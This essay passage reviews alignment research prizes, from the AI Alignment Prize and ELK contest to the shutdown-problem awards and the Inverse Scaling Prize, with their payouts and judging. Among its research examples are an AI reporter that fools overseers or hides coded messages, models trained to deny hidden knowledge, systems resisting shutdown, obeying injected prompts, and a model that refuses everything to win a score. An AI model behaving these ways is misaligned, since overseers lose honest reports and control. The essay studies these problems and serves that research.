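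There is a little evidence that new people made an effort. One reader of the first results, which Mowshowitz and Slepnev published in January 2018, reported starting to work on alignment because of the prize, and was confident that the money was not the reason. The reader guessed that the contest had signaled that serious researchers wanted ideas from amateurs. It also helped that the reader had argued online, as an equal, with one of the winners. Another reader began studying the philosophy of reference for an entry but found nothing useful in it and had too little for a post, so a count of entries would not include that work.

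Other readers came to see the contest as paying for work that would have happened anyway. One lost interest for this reason and forgot about the prize until its closing announcement. A member of the LessWrong staff looked through the awards and believed that every winner either worked on alignment full time or had enough financial support to do so. Turner replied that he was a counterexample, because he developed his first winning idea in his spare time. The staff member had not entered, because producing something good enough to win would have taken about a month.

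The dispute began with the 67-page paper in the second round. A reader asked why a prize meant to stimulate new work should go to a paper already in progress when the round opened. The $10,000 on offer could not plausibly have paid for the work. Under the raffle model, 37 entrants with equal chances of winning, whose time is worth $50 an hour, would each put in about five hours.

A commenter, apparently Christiano, defended the award in a reply below Mowshowitz and Slepnev's announcement. He wanted people doing good alignment work to be consistently well paid. He saw no benefit in refusing to pay for work that would have happened anyway, since the money would stay with him instead of going to a researcher. He argued that refusing would also encourage bad behaviour, because every winner would have to make it look as though they might not have done the work without the prize, and no judge could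 check. Another commenter thought it worth spending an hour or two looking for a way to reward work that would not have happened without the prize, and just rewarding quality if none turned up.

When the prize closed, a commenter defended it on different grounds. Paying leading researchers for what they would have done anyway could change what others expect, even if it is a waste of money over the first few months. If a few people produce most of the valuable research, early prizes will naturally go to those already known for it. Other capable people may later notice a steady source of income and spend the time needed to compete, which could easily take more than a year. Expecting important new work within six months would mean assuming that alignment is fairly easy and that many people can contribute.

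That argument is plausible, but the AI Alignment Prize could not test it, because the contest lasted 14 months and never promised the steady income the argument depends on. Its records support the more modest claim that a few thousand dollars and an appreciative audience can get established researchers to publish ideas they have been keeping to themselves. A grant could pay for the same writing, but a researcher with an unfinished draft is unlikely to apply for one.

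### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

The largest essay prize announced in the field had the narrower purpose of changing the FTX Future Fund's estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive and how dangerous it would be. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022), published on 23 September 2022, offered up to $1.5 million for an essay that did so. It defined AGI roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that transformed the world as much as such systems would.

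The fund published its current estimates and the changes it would pay for.

| Claim | Estimate | Changes that would win $500,000 | Changes that would win $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and suffers an existential catastrophe | 15% | Down to 7% or up to 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | Down to 10% or up to 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
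| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | Down to 30% | None |

An essay could also win $200,000 by becoming the standard reference on one of these questions, or the standard criticism of the fund's position. If nobody won a large prize, the fund promised $50,000 to each of the three most informative entries and $15,000 to each of three to ten others. The fund had therefore committed to paying at least $195,000 in total.

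The sums make sense given the fund's planned spending. It said different answers could change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. For a funder about to give away $300 million, a $1.5 million prize is half of 1% of the budget. Beckstead and colleagues also wanted to test prizes as a way of giving away money, and to see whether critics were right that experts could easily refute speculation about AI if someone made it worth their time.

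Nobody outside the fund could check whether an essay had met the numerical thresholds, although they made the contest look as if it was judged by a metric. The estimates were Beckstead's own, expressed as the odds at which he would be willing to bet either way. A judge persuaded by an essay would have to admit to having been wrong and award it half a million dollars. Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged that entrants might not trust people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk to admit a mistake.

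Their remedy was a second panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. The company Good Judgment would choose them, and they would read a selection of popular or nominated entries. If they thought the fund had wrongly denied someone one of the largest prizes, that person would receive at least $200,000. The fund still kept considerable discretion. It did not promise to read every entry, would not explain its decisions and allowed no appeals.

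The FTX exchange went bankrupt about seven weeks after the announcement and six weeks before the deadline. Beckstead and the rest of the Future Fund's staff had resigned. In an update written in a personal capacity, he said it was very unlikely that anyone would pay the prizes and advised people to save their essays for a contest Open Philanthropy was planning for 2023.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

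Open Philanthropy launched its AI Worldviews Contest in March 2023, asking for new considerations about the arrival of transformative AI and the risk of catastrophe. The contest received 135 submissions. In September, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) named six winners, who shared $225,000.

| Prize | Winner | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
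| $50,000 | Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI abilities will suddenly outrun alignment |
| $37,500 | Wheaton | AI systems have less than a 1% chance of becoming deceptively aligned by default |
| $37,500 | Freitas-Groff | Comparable past events can give a starting estimate of the risk |
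| $25,000 | Cohen | Training AI to imitate people is probably safe from existential catastrophe |
| $25,000 | Bates | Accounting for uncertainty in each step of the argument lowers the estimated risk |

Open Philanthropy also gave its largest award, a $75,000 recognition prize, to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a 2022 tournament in which participants forecast threats to human survival. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. The award was separate from the contest. The contest did not prompt the work, since the tournament had finished five months before the contest opened.

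Readers asked whether the essays had changed anyone's mind. Chris Leong, the first to ask, thought the choice of winners suggested that Open Philanthropy had become less worried about AI. Schukraft replied that the organisation had no single view, and that even the judges had not changed their views "a ton". They had asked for challenges to their position, so he was not surprised that the winning essays were more sceptical than the judges.

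Another reader, ShayBenMoshe, asked more specifically whether any submission had informed a judge in one of the ways listed in the contest rules, such as changing an estimate, widening or narrowing its range, or clarifying a concept. Schukraft did not answer in that discussion. When the contest opened, the judges' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070 ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Publishing updated ranges after the judging would have at least partly answered the question.

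The judges warned that they did not endorse every argument in the winning essays and sometimes disagreed with an essay's conclusion. Mowshowitz, who had helped run the AI Alignment Prize, objected that readers could not tell which points the judges found valuable and which they rejected. He expected most of the effort by entrants and judges to be wasted. Zach Stein-Perlman worried that people would put the winning essays on reading lists because a prominent funder had chosen them.

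Much of the criticism concerned the essay on financial markets. It argued that if investors expected AI to make them much richer soon, or to kill them, they would have less reason to save, and interest rates would be higher than they were. Mowshowitz had written a rebuttal when the essay first appeared and still stood by it. Matthew Barnett thought that news of transformative AI might make people more eager to invest, which could push interest rates down. Ted Sanders, who had also entered an essay, defended the winners, arguing that the views of investors with money at stake are some evidence, even if they may be wrong.

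Sanders, however, complained that five of the six winning essays seemed to be about risk, when he had expected half the prizes to go to essays on when AGI would arrive. He would have liked to know the judges' preferences beforehand. People who felt misled in 2023 might put less work into the next contest. Another entrant, Geoffrey Miller, asked for the judges' reactions to his essay, if necessary in private. The much smaller AI Alignment Prize had sent many entrants comments by email.

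### Whether entrants can rely on a promise

A contestant has to trust the sponsor to be solvent, fair and still interested months later. In the raffle model, any doubt about payment has the same effect as a smaller prize. If entrants see a one-in-four chance that the sponsor won't pay, a $1.5 million prize motivates them no more than a guaranteed $1,125,000 would. Cautious entrants will discount the prize further.

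The Future Fund had put more thought into fairness than most sponsors, but its safeguards did not cover the risk that it would become insolvent. The superforecasters could recommend an award against the fund's wishes, but the fund would still have had to pay it. Depositing the guaranteed $195,000 with an independent organisation before announcing the contest might have protected entrants better. Doing the same for the largest prizes would have been harder, because the sponsor would have had to set aside millions of dollars it did not expect to pay.

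Open Philanthropy's contest let people reuse their essays, so their work was not entirely wasted. But its first prizes were one-thirtieth of the Future Fund's maximum, and nobody was obliged to offer a replacement. An entrant working on a problem that interested only one sponsor would have had nowhere else to submit the work.

A sponsor can also earn trust by paying small prizes quickly. Christiano, Mowshowitz and Slepnev had no institution behind them, but they announced their first winners about two weeks after the deadline and paid three times what they had promised, which gave anyone considering the second round good reason to believe them. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay entered in Dwarkesh Patel's contest, argues that trusted judges can work from a looser standard when a sponsor cannot specify success exactly, but that this trust takes time to build. A sponsor that wants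 people to work on a hard problem for a year may therefore need to run several smaller contests first, and to tell the losers enough about its decisions that they will enter again.

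## Prizes for proposals on a stated theoretical problem

The AI Alignment Prize let entrants choose their own topic. Two later programmes posed specific unsolved problems and asked for ideas. The Alignment Research Center ran its ELK contest in January and February 2022, and AI Alignment Awards ran contests on goal misgeneralization and the shutdown problem from late 2022 to May 2023. Neither organiser expected a full solution from most entrants, so both had to decide how much partial solutions were worth.

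### What ELK asks for

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible series of actions. People rate some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video this model rates highest.

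Some of those plans will be too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look fine. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must have calculated that the thief would block the camera. The fact people most want to know, that the diamond is gone, is somewhere in those internal calculations but not in the video.

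Developers could add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on simple break-ins, where people can be sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly about complicated ones.

Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator finds what the predictor has calculated about the diamond and puts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond and reports where it is. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. People are right about simple break-ins, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. When a thief puts a picture in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that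 the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

Careless training would make the problem worse. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes hypothetical developers who mark a language model's answers right or wrong to stop it repeating superstitions about broken mirrors. If they mistakenly mark one false answer as right, their marks no longer all fit the rule "tell the truth", but they still fit the rule "say what the questioner thinks is true".

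Adding more cameras might work for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on staying ahead of a system that searches for plans to fool them. They look for a training strategy that works even in the worst case. Their method is a game in which a builder proposes a strategy and a breaker describes a situation where that strategy would produce the human simulator. The situation only has to be possible, not likely.

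For example, a builder might penalise complicated reporters, since simulating a person's whole train of thought seems more complicated than looking up one fact. The breaker can reply with a predictor that represents the world atom by atom. Translating its calculations into statements about diamonds could then be more complicated than simulating a person, so the penalty would favour the wrong reporter.

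In another strategy, the builder penalises a reporter that gives sensible answers when attached to many different predictors, because it is probably ignoring them all. Similarly, someone who doubts a Chinese interpreter could play them a recording in Klingon, and a fluent translation would show that the interpreter was making things up. But a human simulator could avoid this penalty by checking whether its predictor works in the usual way and giving inconsistent answers if it doesn't.

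### How the contest worked

Anyone could enter the contest by proposing a strategy, and the Alignment Research Center would look for a situation in which it failed. The center published a list of nine features of the situations in which its own strategies had failed. For instance, translating the predictor's knowledge might take far more computation than simulating a person, and tampering might leave no trace that any later action could reveal. Entrants had to propose a strategy that would work in a situation with all nine features, or explain why some of them were impossible or could not occur together.

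An entrant described a training strategy, and the judges looked for a counterexample. If they had to invent something new about the situation to break the strategy, the entrant won at least $5,000, even if they found the flaw soon after reading the entry. The $50,000 tier was for a strategy the judges had not already considered that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. The judges offered amounts in between for promising ideas they already knew, and for entries that clarified the problem or included a new counterexample.

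When several people submitted similar ideas, the Alignment Research Center could publish the idea, with credit, alongside a counterexample that every later entry had to address. This kept the organisers from paying repeatedly for one idea and helped later entrants avoid approaches that had already been countered. It also gave people a reason to hurry, which a fixed deadline normally avoids, because a proposal worth $5,000 in January could be worth nothing in February. Splitting an idea into several entries didn't help, since the rules guaranteed each person only the prize for their best entry.

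Before the deadline, entrants could email a rough outline for early feedback. The judges said they would try to reply with a verdict ranging from "This qualifies" to "This definitely doesn't qualify", sometimes naming an issue that the full version would have to address. They also invited people to ask basic questions in public. One entrant sent the Alignment Research Center two sketchy proposals, was told that existing counterexamples probably ruled them out, and posted them so that the judges could explain why. Such feedback could save a newcomer days of work on an idea that already had a known counterexample.

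The organisers also told entrants that they doubted better training data alone could solve ELK. They suspected that a solution would have to "open up the black box" by scoring the reporter's internal structure as well as its answers, and said they would hold proposals based only on behaviour to a higher standard.

Four people received money for ideas they had put forward before the contest: David Dalrymple ($5,000), Ramana Kumar ($3,000), John Maxwell ($2,000) and Yonadav Shavit ($1,000). These were in effect recognition prizes inside an inducement contest. They showed new entrants what sort of idea earned money and ensured that nobody lost out by having shared an idea early. Later entries also had to overcome counterexamples to these four proposals, which the judges added to the existing list.

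The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers entries that arrived before 14 January. The 30 proposals, from 25 people, earned a total of $70,000. The announcement reports eight recipients but names only seven. Sam Marks received the largest prize, $20,000.

The contest received 197 proposals by its 15 February deadline and awarded $274,000 in total. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists 32 full prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, so nobody won the advertised maximum of $50,000. Excluding the 24 honourable mentions, the average prize was about $7,800.

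The first 30 proposals earned an average of about $2,300 each and the other 167 about $1,200, assuming the final total includes the first round, as it appears to. The growing list of counterexamples may have made later entries harder to write, and the earliest entrants may have been the best prepared.

### What entrants proposed and how the judges broke it

The number and quality of the entries surprised the judges. They found that most entries followed approaches the judges had already considered, and that different people's proposals were more alike than expected. The results list winners under six strategies. The table counts each team once. Holden Karnofsky, who was ineligible for prize money, appears under two of the strategies.

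| Strategy | People and teams listed | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reward a reporter whose answers are useful to another AI | 16 | The reporter hides a code in its answers |
| Penalise a reporter that uses too much of the predictor's state | 6 | Working out what a person would believe sometimes takes less of the state than finding the truth |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | 3 | A stronger predictor starts to represent the world in a completely different way |
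| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | 2 | The compression itself simulates a person |
| Penalise sudden changes in the reporter's answers | 1 | The predictor's state does not change smoothly when the world does |
| Alter the state so that one answer changes, and check that the others stay plausible | 1 | The reporter recognises the alteration and makes up a consistent story |

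More than half of those listed had worked on the same strategy, so the worry about duplicated effort in large contests was justified here. One commenter on *ELK First Round Contest Winners* looked forward to the proposals being published so that people could build on each other's ideas, but by then many entrants had independently arrived at the same strategy.

In the most popular strategy, developers train a second AI on some task, usually guessing the predictor's internal state, and let it see the reporter's answers. They reward the reporter when the second AI does well, hoping that true answers about the diamond will help more than a description of what a deceived person would think.

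The reporter could cheat by hiding a message in its choice of words. "The diamond is safe" might mean one thing to the second AI and "the gem is secure" another. The judges thought a reporter could almost always do this, so a proposal that failed this way got only an honourable mention. Better proposals restricted the reporter to a few possible answers and checked that they were consistent. To find a way for the reporter to cheat under these proposals, the judges had to imagine questions that the available evidence leaves open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A reporter could invent answers to such questions and use them as its code without contradicting itself. The judges considered this a substantial extra assumption about the world, so these proposals won full prizes.

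Marks is the only winner listed for the strategy that penalises sudden changes. The strategy starts from an example in which a robber puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. The screen goes up twice as fast in each attempt until, on the tenth, it goes up between two frames and the camera doesn't record the movement. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, so a direct translator would answer questions about them in almost the same way. A human simulator would report the diamond missing nine times and then report it safe. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's state has barely changed.

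The judges replied that a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also have to change abruptly. The judges had not found a definition of smoothness that avoided this problem.

After the results, a commenter and a judge argued about how far the worst-case standard should go. Some entrants had reasoned that a human simulator must contain a model of human beliefs, and proposed penalising any reporter that could easily be adapted to predict people. The judges objected that the reporter could contain the same model in scrambled form, and pointed to a cryptographic technique for hiding how a program works. The commenter quoted an estimate that one version of this technique would need about 10²⁷ years to scramble a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers. A judge answered that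 scrambling multiplies the computation needed by a constant, while the breaker can make the gap between simulating and translating as large as they like. The commenter conceded the point under the contest's rules, but still expected the scrambling to fail in practice.

Another commenter thought that requiring a strategy to work for every possible model ruled out the most promising research. Training data never fully determine what a model learns, so on this view any solution has to assume something about the model's structure. The Alignment Research Center preferred to relax the problem only after finding a fundamental reason why the original version could not be solved.

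The judges admitted to making many fuzzy decisions and applying slightly inconsistent standards in the two halves of the contest. They did not have time to correct mistakes. One entrant insisted that no known counterexample applied to a proposal that had received an honourable mention. The judge who replied misremembered the proposal at first, then realised he had been discussing a different entry by the same person. He agreed that the proposal looked more promising than some others, and sketched a possible counterexample that he had not fully worked out. Under the rules, the proposal could have been worth at least $5,000 instead of $1,000 if that counterexample was new.

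### ELK research since the contest

Soon after the contest, Mark Xu, who helped write the original report, put the chance of a complete worst-case solution to ELK at about one in three. The Alignment Research Center then released a paper on the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. The center described making this idea precise as central to its approach to ELK.

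Four years later, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that one kind of solution cannot work. They consider an AI system that answers questions about the weather using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can check answers about those measurements, but nobody has measured the sunshine, so their feedback can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining. The system might learn to give its best estimate of the sunshine, or whatever answer an evaluator would accept.

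Friedl and colleagues prove that a training strategy based only on behaviour, with no preference between equally capable systems, cannot guarantee an honest system. Even if every evaluation during training is correct, the strategy may produce a system that simulates the evaluation. An honest system might still be the likely result, and the theorem does not cover methods that also inspect a system's internal workings. That fits the advice ELK entrants received in 2022. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, had won first prize in the second round of the AI Alignment Prize.

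Other researchers have used language models they can test instead of an imaginary vault. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but, when asked directly, denied knowing the user's gender. An automated auditor then tried to discover the secret. The techniques that worked best involved writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model complete it. Because the researchers had planted the secrets themselves, they could check the auditor's guesses against a known answer, which people facing the ELK problem don't have.

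*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason for optimism about current systems. It estimates what a model believes about an event from many of the model's responses, and compares this estimate with the probability the model gives when asked once. For the best models, the single answer provides over 90% of the predictive power of the full estimate. Weaker models do considerably worse. Since the method works from outputs, it could miss knowledge that does not affect any of the responses it uses.

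*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method that tells a language model how good its oversight is, over a range of levels, so that developers can later ask it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. Some ELK entrants had suggested something similar: labelling training examples by the quality of the human judgement behind them, then asking for a higher quality than any in the data. The judges objected that a model might learn how the labels were produced and behave badly when given a label that the process could never have produced. The newer method could fail in the same way, though the objection doesn't establish how often it would.

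The research group EleutherAI also took up the problem in its project description *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and considers it a core difficulty in alignment. The problem remains unsolved in the worst case, but its research community is larger than the one the contest drew on.

At least two ELK winners seem to have contributed to the later work. Samuel Marks, apparently the winner of the $20,000 prize, is the last author of the paper on secret knowledge. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), which came out of a training programme for alignment researchers, thanks him for his advice. Jacob Hilton won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another. He is now at the Alignment Research Center and helped write the announcement of its White-Box Estimation Challenge. Neither career shows that the prize drew the winner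 into alignment research, and several other winners, including Abram Demski, already worked in the field.

### The AI Alignment Awards

AI Alignment Awards, with funding from Open Philanthropy, chose problems that were easier to explain but harder to judge.

The first contest was about goal misgeneralization, as in the game-playing program that runs to the right instead of fetching the coin. The intended goal and the wrong one lead to the same behaviour in training, which is also why developers can't tell a human simulator from a direct translator. Entrants could propose ways to prevent, detect or predict the problem, or give new examples of it. One suggested example was a system trained to care only about the next ten steps that instead learns to plan further ahead.

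The shutdown problem arises because a system can usually achieve more of its goal if it stays switched on, so a capable one has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Rewarding it for shutting down may instead lead it to try to get itself switched off. A well-designed system would shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, would not try to influence whether anyone presses it, and would otherwise do useful work. The contest accepted proposed designs, stricter definitions of the problem and new reasons to think it is difficult.

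*Announcing AI Alignment Awards* asked for essays of about 500 words and offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. The organisers first posted outdated rules by mistake, and a reader noticed that they differed from the website on the word limit, the deadline and the judges. The old rules gave half the marks for explaining how a proposal addressed the problem or otherwise advanced the field, a quarter for understanding the problem, and a quarter for stating the proposal's limitations. The organisers replaced those rules and later moved the deadline from 1 March to 1 May 2023.

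The contests received 118 submissions. Five won $1,000 each and seven won between $5,000 and $16,000, which adds up to $66,000.

| Prize | Winner | Problem | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | Elliott Thornley | Shutdown | Design agents with no preference about when shutdown happens |
| $11,000 | Maximilian Snyder | Shutdown | Two attractive requirements for a solution contradict each other |
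| $11,000 | Thane Ruthenis | Goal misgeneralization | Systems learn goals that are causes of the intended goal or lead up to it |
| $6,000 | Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer, Kamile Lukosiute and Karina Nguyen | Shutdown | Use language models to write tests of other models' behaviour |
| $6,000 | Elliot Nelson | Shutdown | Make shutdown valuable to an agent by correcting its beliefs before restarting it |
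| $6,000 | Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa | Goal misgeneralization | Train an agent together with a simplified explanation of its behaviour |
| $5,000 | Paul de Font-Reaulx | Goal misgeneralization | Predict what people want from how their values depend on one another |

Thornley proved two theorems showing that, under certain conditions, more useful agents will try to cause or prevent their own shutdown in more situations. He then looked for the condition that a designer could most safely give up, and chose completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them.

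A small bonus settles the choice for an agent that is exactly indifferent between two options, but often not for a person who is undecided. Someone who can't decide between a career in music and one in law will probably still be undecided if the law firm adds $100 to its offer. Thornley proposed making an agent undecided in this way about when it is shut down, so that it would have little reason to spend effort on changing the time. Developers would place the agent in the same environment repeatedly and reward it for dividing its choices evenly between earlier and later shutdown.

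The judge Nate Soares praised Thornley for dividing the problem into smaller assumptions and asking which of them a designer could weaken. He wanted a shorter argument and more about the consequences of giving up standard rules of rational choice, but called the entry "a great start". Thornley later published a version of the theorems in *Philosophical Studies*, and in 2024 he and several co-authors trained simple agents in small simulated worlds with a reward based on his proposal. This is the clearest case of an entry in either contest growing into a research programme, although he might have pursued it without the prize.

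Snyder's result concerns two requirements that seem hard to reject. First, if two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected score. Second, the agent should prefer an action that scores higher than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, regardless of how the two actions affect the chance of shutdown. The second requirement means the agent won't give up any score to influence whether it is shut down. These invented numbers show how the two requirements clash.

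| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 10 | 1.9 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 9 | 8.1 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2.0 |

The first requirement makes the agent prefer A to B, and C to D, because the chance of shutdown is the same within each pair. The second makes it prefer B to C, and D to A, because the preferred option scores higher in both cases. So the agent prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, and has no best choice. Snyder proved that a similar clash can arise for any goal that isn't trivial, so every solution to the shutdown problem must give up at least one of the requirements. Soares expected the result to be a useful test for other proposals, whose designers could now say which requirement they were abandoning and why.

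The judges also rewarded people for understanding a problem. Ruthenis argued that a system may learn something that leads to the intended goal instead of the goal itself. Evolution, for example, selected humans for passing on their genes and produced parents who love their children. John Wentworth, another judge, did not find the proposed solution particularly promising and noted that Ruthenis recognised this too, but he credited Ruthenis with an unusually strong grasp of one part of the alignment problem. Ruthenis had already won an ELK prize, so this award did not bring a newcomer into the field.

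The entry from Perez and his colleagues was a large, finished study that had generated 154 sets of test questions. Perez was an adviser to the contest, so his three teammates split the $6,000. The prospect of $2,000 each is unlikely to have prompted a project of that size. Jan Betley, who won a smaller award of $1,000 in the shutdown contest, may have had more influence on later research. Betley appears to be first author on a 2025 paper showing that training a language model on a narrow task can make it misaligned much more broadly.

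### How the two designs compare

| | ELK contest | AI Alignment Awards |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 197 | 118 |
| Awards, including honourable mentions | 56 | 12 |
| Largest sum advertised for one entry | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Largest sum paid | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| Total paid | $274,000 | $66,000 |
| Average per entry | $1,391 | $559 |

ELK had the more precise target, because entrants could check their proposals against the published counterexamples. The Awards gave entrants two research papers to start from and a list of possible contributions, but no comparable test. The organisers said that many of the core problems in alignment, including these two, were not defined well enough for precise criteria. A contest also can't easily measure progress on a problem when specialists disagree about whether it is still open. One researcher with several papers on corrigibility thought the technical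 side of the shutdown problem was mostly solved, and that the real difficulty was getting companies to use the solutions.

The looser design let the Awards pay for an impossibility theorem, a set of experiments and a philosophical argument in the same contest. ELK's worst-case rule excluded ideas that might work well enough in practice, such as adding sensors or training in realistic simulations. Entrants to the Awards got less help, however. They could ask about the rules, but the announcement did not offer to check outlines, and comments on the winning entries were published too late for anyone to revise an essay.

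Judging probably took much less work for the Awards. At 500 words each, the 118 essays would come to about 59,000 words, and the organisers planned to have students and junior researchers screen them if there were many. Some readers objected to the choice of senior judges, and the corrigibility researcher thought it strange to expect progress from 500-word essays screened by students. The strongest entries also came with longer papers, which took more time to assess.

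The ELK judges had to understand each proposal well enough to find how it could fail, and they could not easily delegate that work. At an hour each, 197 proposals would take almost five working weeks, not counting emails and public questions. That work took time from the few people best placed to work on the problem themselves. They had already written the long report that made the contest possible, and its distinction between a direct translator and a human simulator is still in use in 2026.

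For $274,000, a funder could have employed two researchers for a year at $137,000 each and given them time to pursue an idea past its first counterexample. The ELK contest spent that much and drew 197 shorter attempts, most of which used approaches the judges already knew. The contest looks like poor value compared with the two salaries as a way to solve the problem, but better value as a way to teach it to many people, if enough of them went on to use what they learned.

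## Prizes with a measurable target

When a contest judges entries by a metric, a computer can score them, which spares the organisers most of the work that the ELK judges had to do. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest on finding hidden behaviour in neural networks, received 1,210 submissions, about six times as many as ELK.

A published metric also lets entrants test an idea on their own and see how far it falls short. It gives unknown researchers less reason to fear that the judges will favour people they know.

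Entrants may improve their score without serving the aim behind it. Suppose an organiser offers a prize for the language model that gives the fewest harmful answers. A model that refuses every question would win. Developers face the same problem when they train an AI system on a score.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. As they add computing power and data, its predictions improve, and it usually gets better at other tasks too. On some tasks, however, larger models do worse than smaller ones, which researchers call inverse scaling. This could be a warning for alignment, because the training might be encouraging unwanted behaviour that more training would make worse.

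In *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize ($250k Prize Pool)*, from June 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues offered $250,000 for examples of inverse scaling. They also sought entrants outside the alignment community. NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* appeared on the website of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for researchers who study language with computers.

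An entry was a set of at least 300 questions with their correct answers. Entrants also had to explain why failure on the task mattered and plot the results for GPT-3 models of different sizes. According to the organisers' paper on the contest, *Inverse Scaling* by McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), they supplied software that ran in a web browser, arranged free use of GPT-3 for everyone who asked, and set up an online workspace where entrants could find collaborators. This help reduced the time and money needed to enter, which in the contest model should attract more people for the same prize money.

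The contest had two rounds. First-round entrants received reviews, along with results from additional models, and could improve their entries for the second round. Even two first-round winners did so.

The organisers planned up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and one grand prize of $100,000. Their rubric set a minimum standard for accepting a task and a higher one for the grand prize.

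| Criterion | Accepted task | Grand prize |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the trend | Results fall roughly steadily as public models get larger | Results fall at every step |
| Generality | The fall appears in some public and some private models | It appears in every model tested |
| Importance | A fairly convincing case that the failure could harm people or shows where models fail | A very convincing case, with significant implications for research or deployment |
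| Novelty and surprise | New and somewhat surprising | New, surprising and informative about language models |
| Coverage | Several varieties and phrasings of the task | Almost all the important ones |
| Reproducibility | A weaker fall when someone rebuilds the task from its description | A fall at least about as strong |

A reviewer could judge the first two criteria from a graph. Testing reproducibility required an experiment, and the other three criteria were largely matters of opinion. An entry therefore needed the right measurements to qualify, but how much it could win depended heavily on reviewers' opinions.

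An entrant could easily produce a falling graph by cheating, for example by submitting simple true-or-false questions with the answers swapped, because a better model would get more of them "wrong". The organisers therefore paid workers to answer at least 50 questions from each winning task. The workers agreed with the official answers between 98% and 100% of the time.

An entrant could also have tried thousands of questions and kept those on which GPT-3 happened to get worse with size. To catch this, the organisers tested entries on models from Anthropic and DeepMind that entrants could not use. They also warned about one of their scoring methods, which compared a model's answers to two prompts. If a model improved quickly on one prompt and slowly on the other, the gap grew and looked like inverse scaling, even though the model was getting better at both. None of the winners used that method.

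Some winning tasks had weaknesses. One, Modus Tollens, asked whether a logical conclusion was correct. A reader of *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*, the closing announcement, noticed in the data that the right answer always seemed to be yes. A model that tended to answer no would fail the task without making any error of logic. Another reader got one OpenAI model to behave correctly on a different winning task just by changing the word "sentences" to "inputs" in the instructions.

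### What the Inverse Scaling Prize bought

The contest closed on 27 October 2022 after 50 submissions in the first round and 49 in the second. The closing announcement gives the total as "over 80 unique submissions" rather than 99, probably because some people resubmitted improved versions of the same task. The organisers awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned.

| Winning task | What the model had to do | Suspected reason larger models did worse |
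|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, including a typing error | They rely on familiar text over the instructions |
| Memo Trap | End a well-known saying with a different word | Same |
| Redefine | Give the first digit of π after reading that π now means 462 | Same |
| Prompt Injection | Capitalise a sentence containing a command, without obeying it | Same |
| Modus Tollens | Conclude that John has no pet, given that any pet of his would come with a dog and he has no dog | They imitate human mistakes |
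| Pattern Match Suppression | End an alternating series of letters unexpectedly | They do an easier task instead |
| NeQA | Say which of two things a beagle is not | Same |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Same |
| Into the Unknown | Pick a new fact that would explain an event, not one already given | Same |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, after examples in which every good bet won and every bad one lost | They learn the wrong rule from the examples |
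| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after many examples with one answer and a final example with another | Same |

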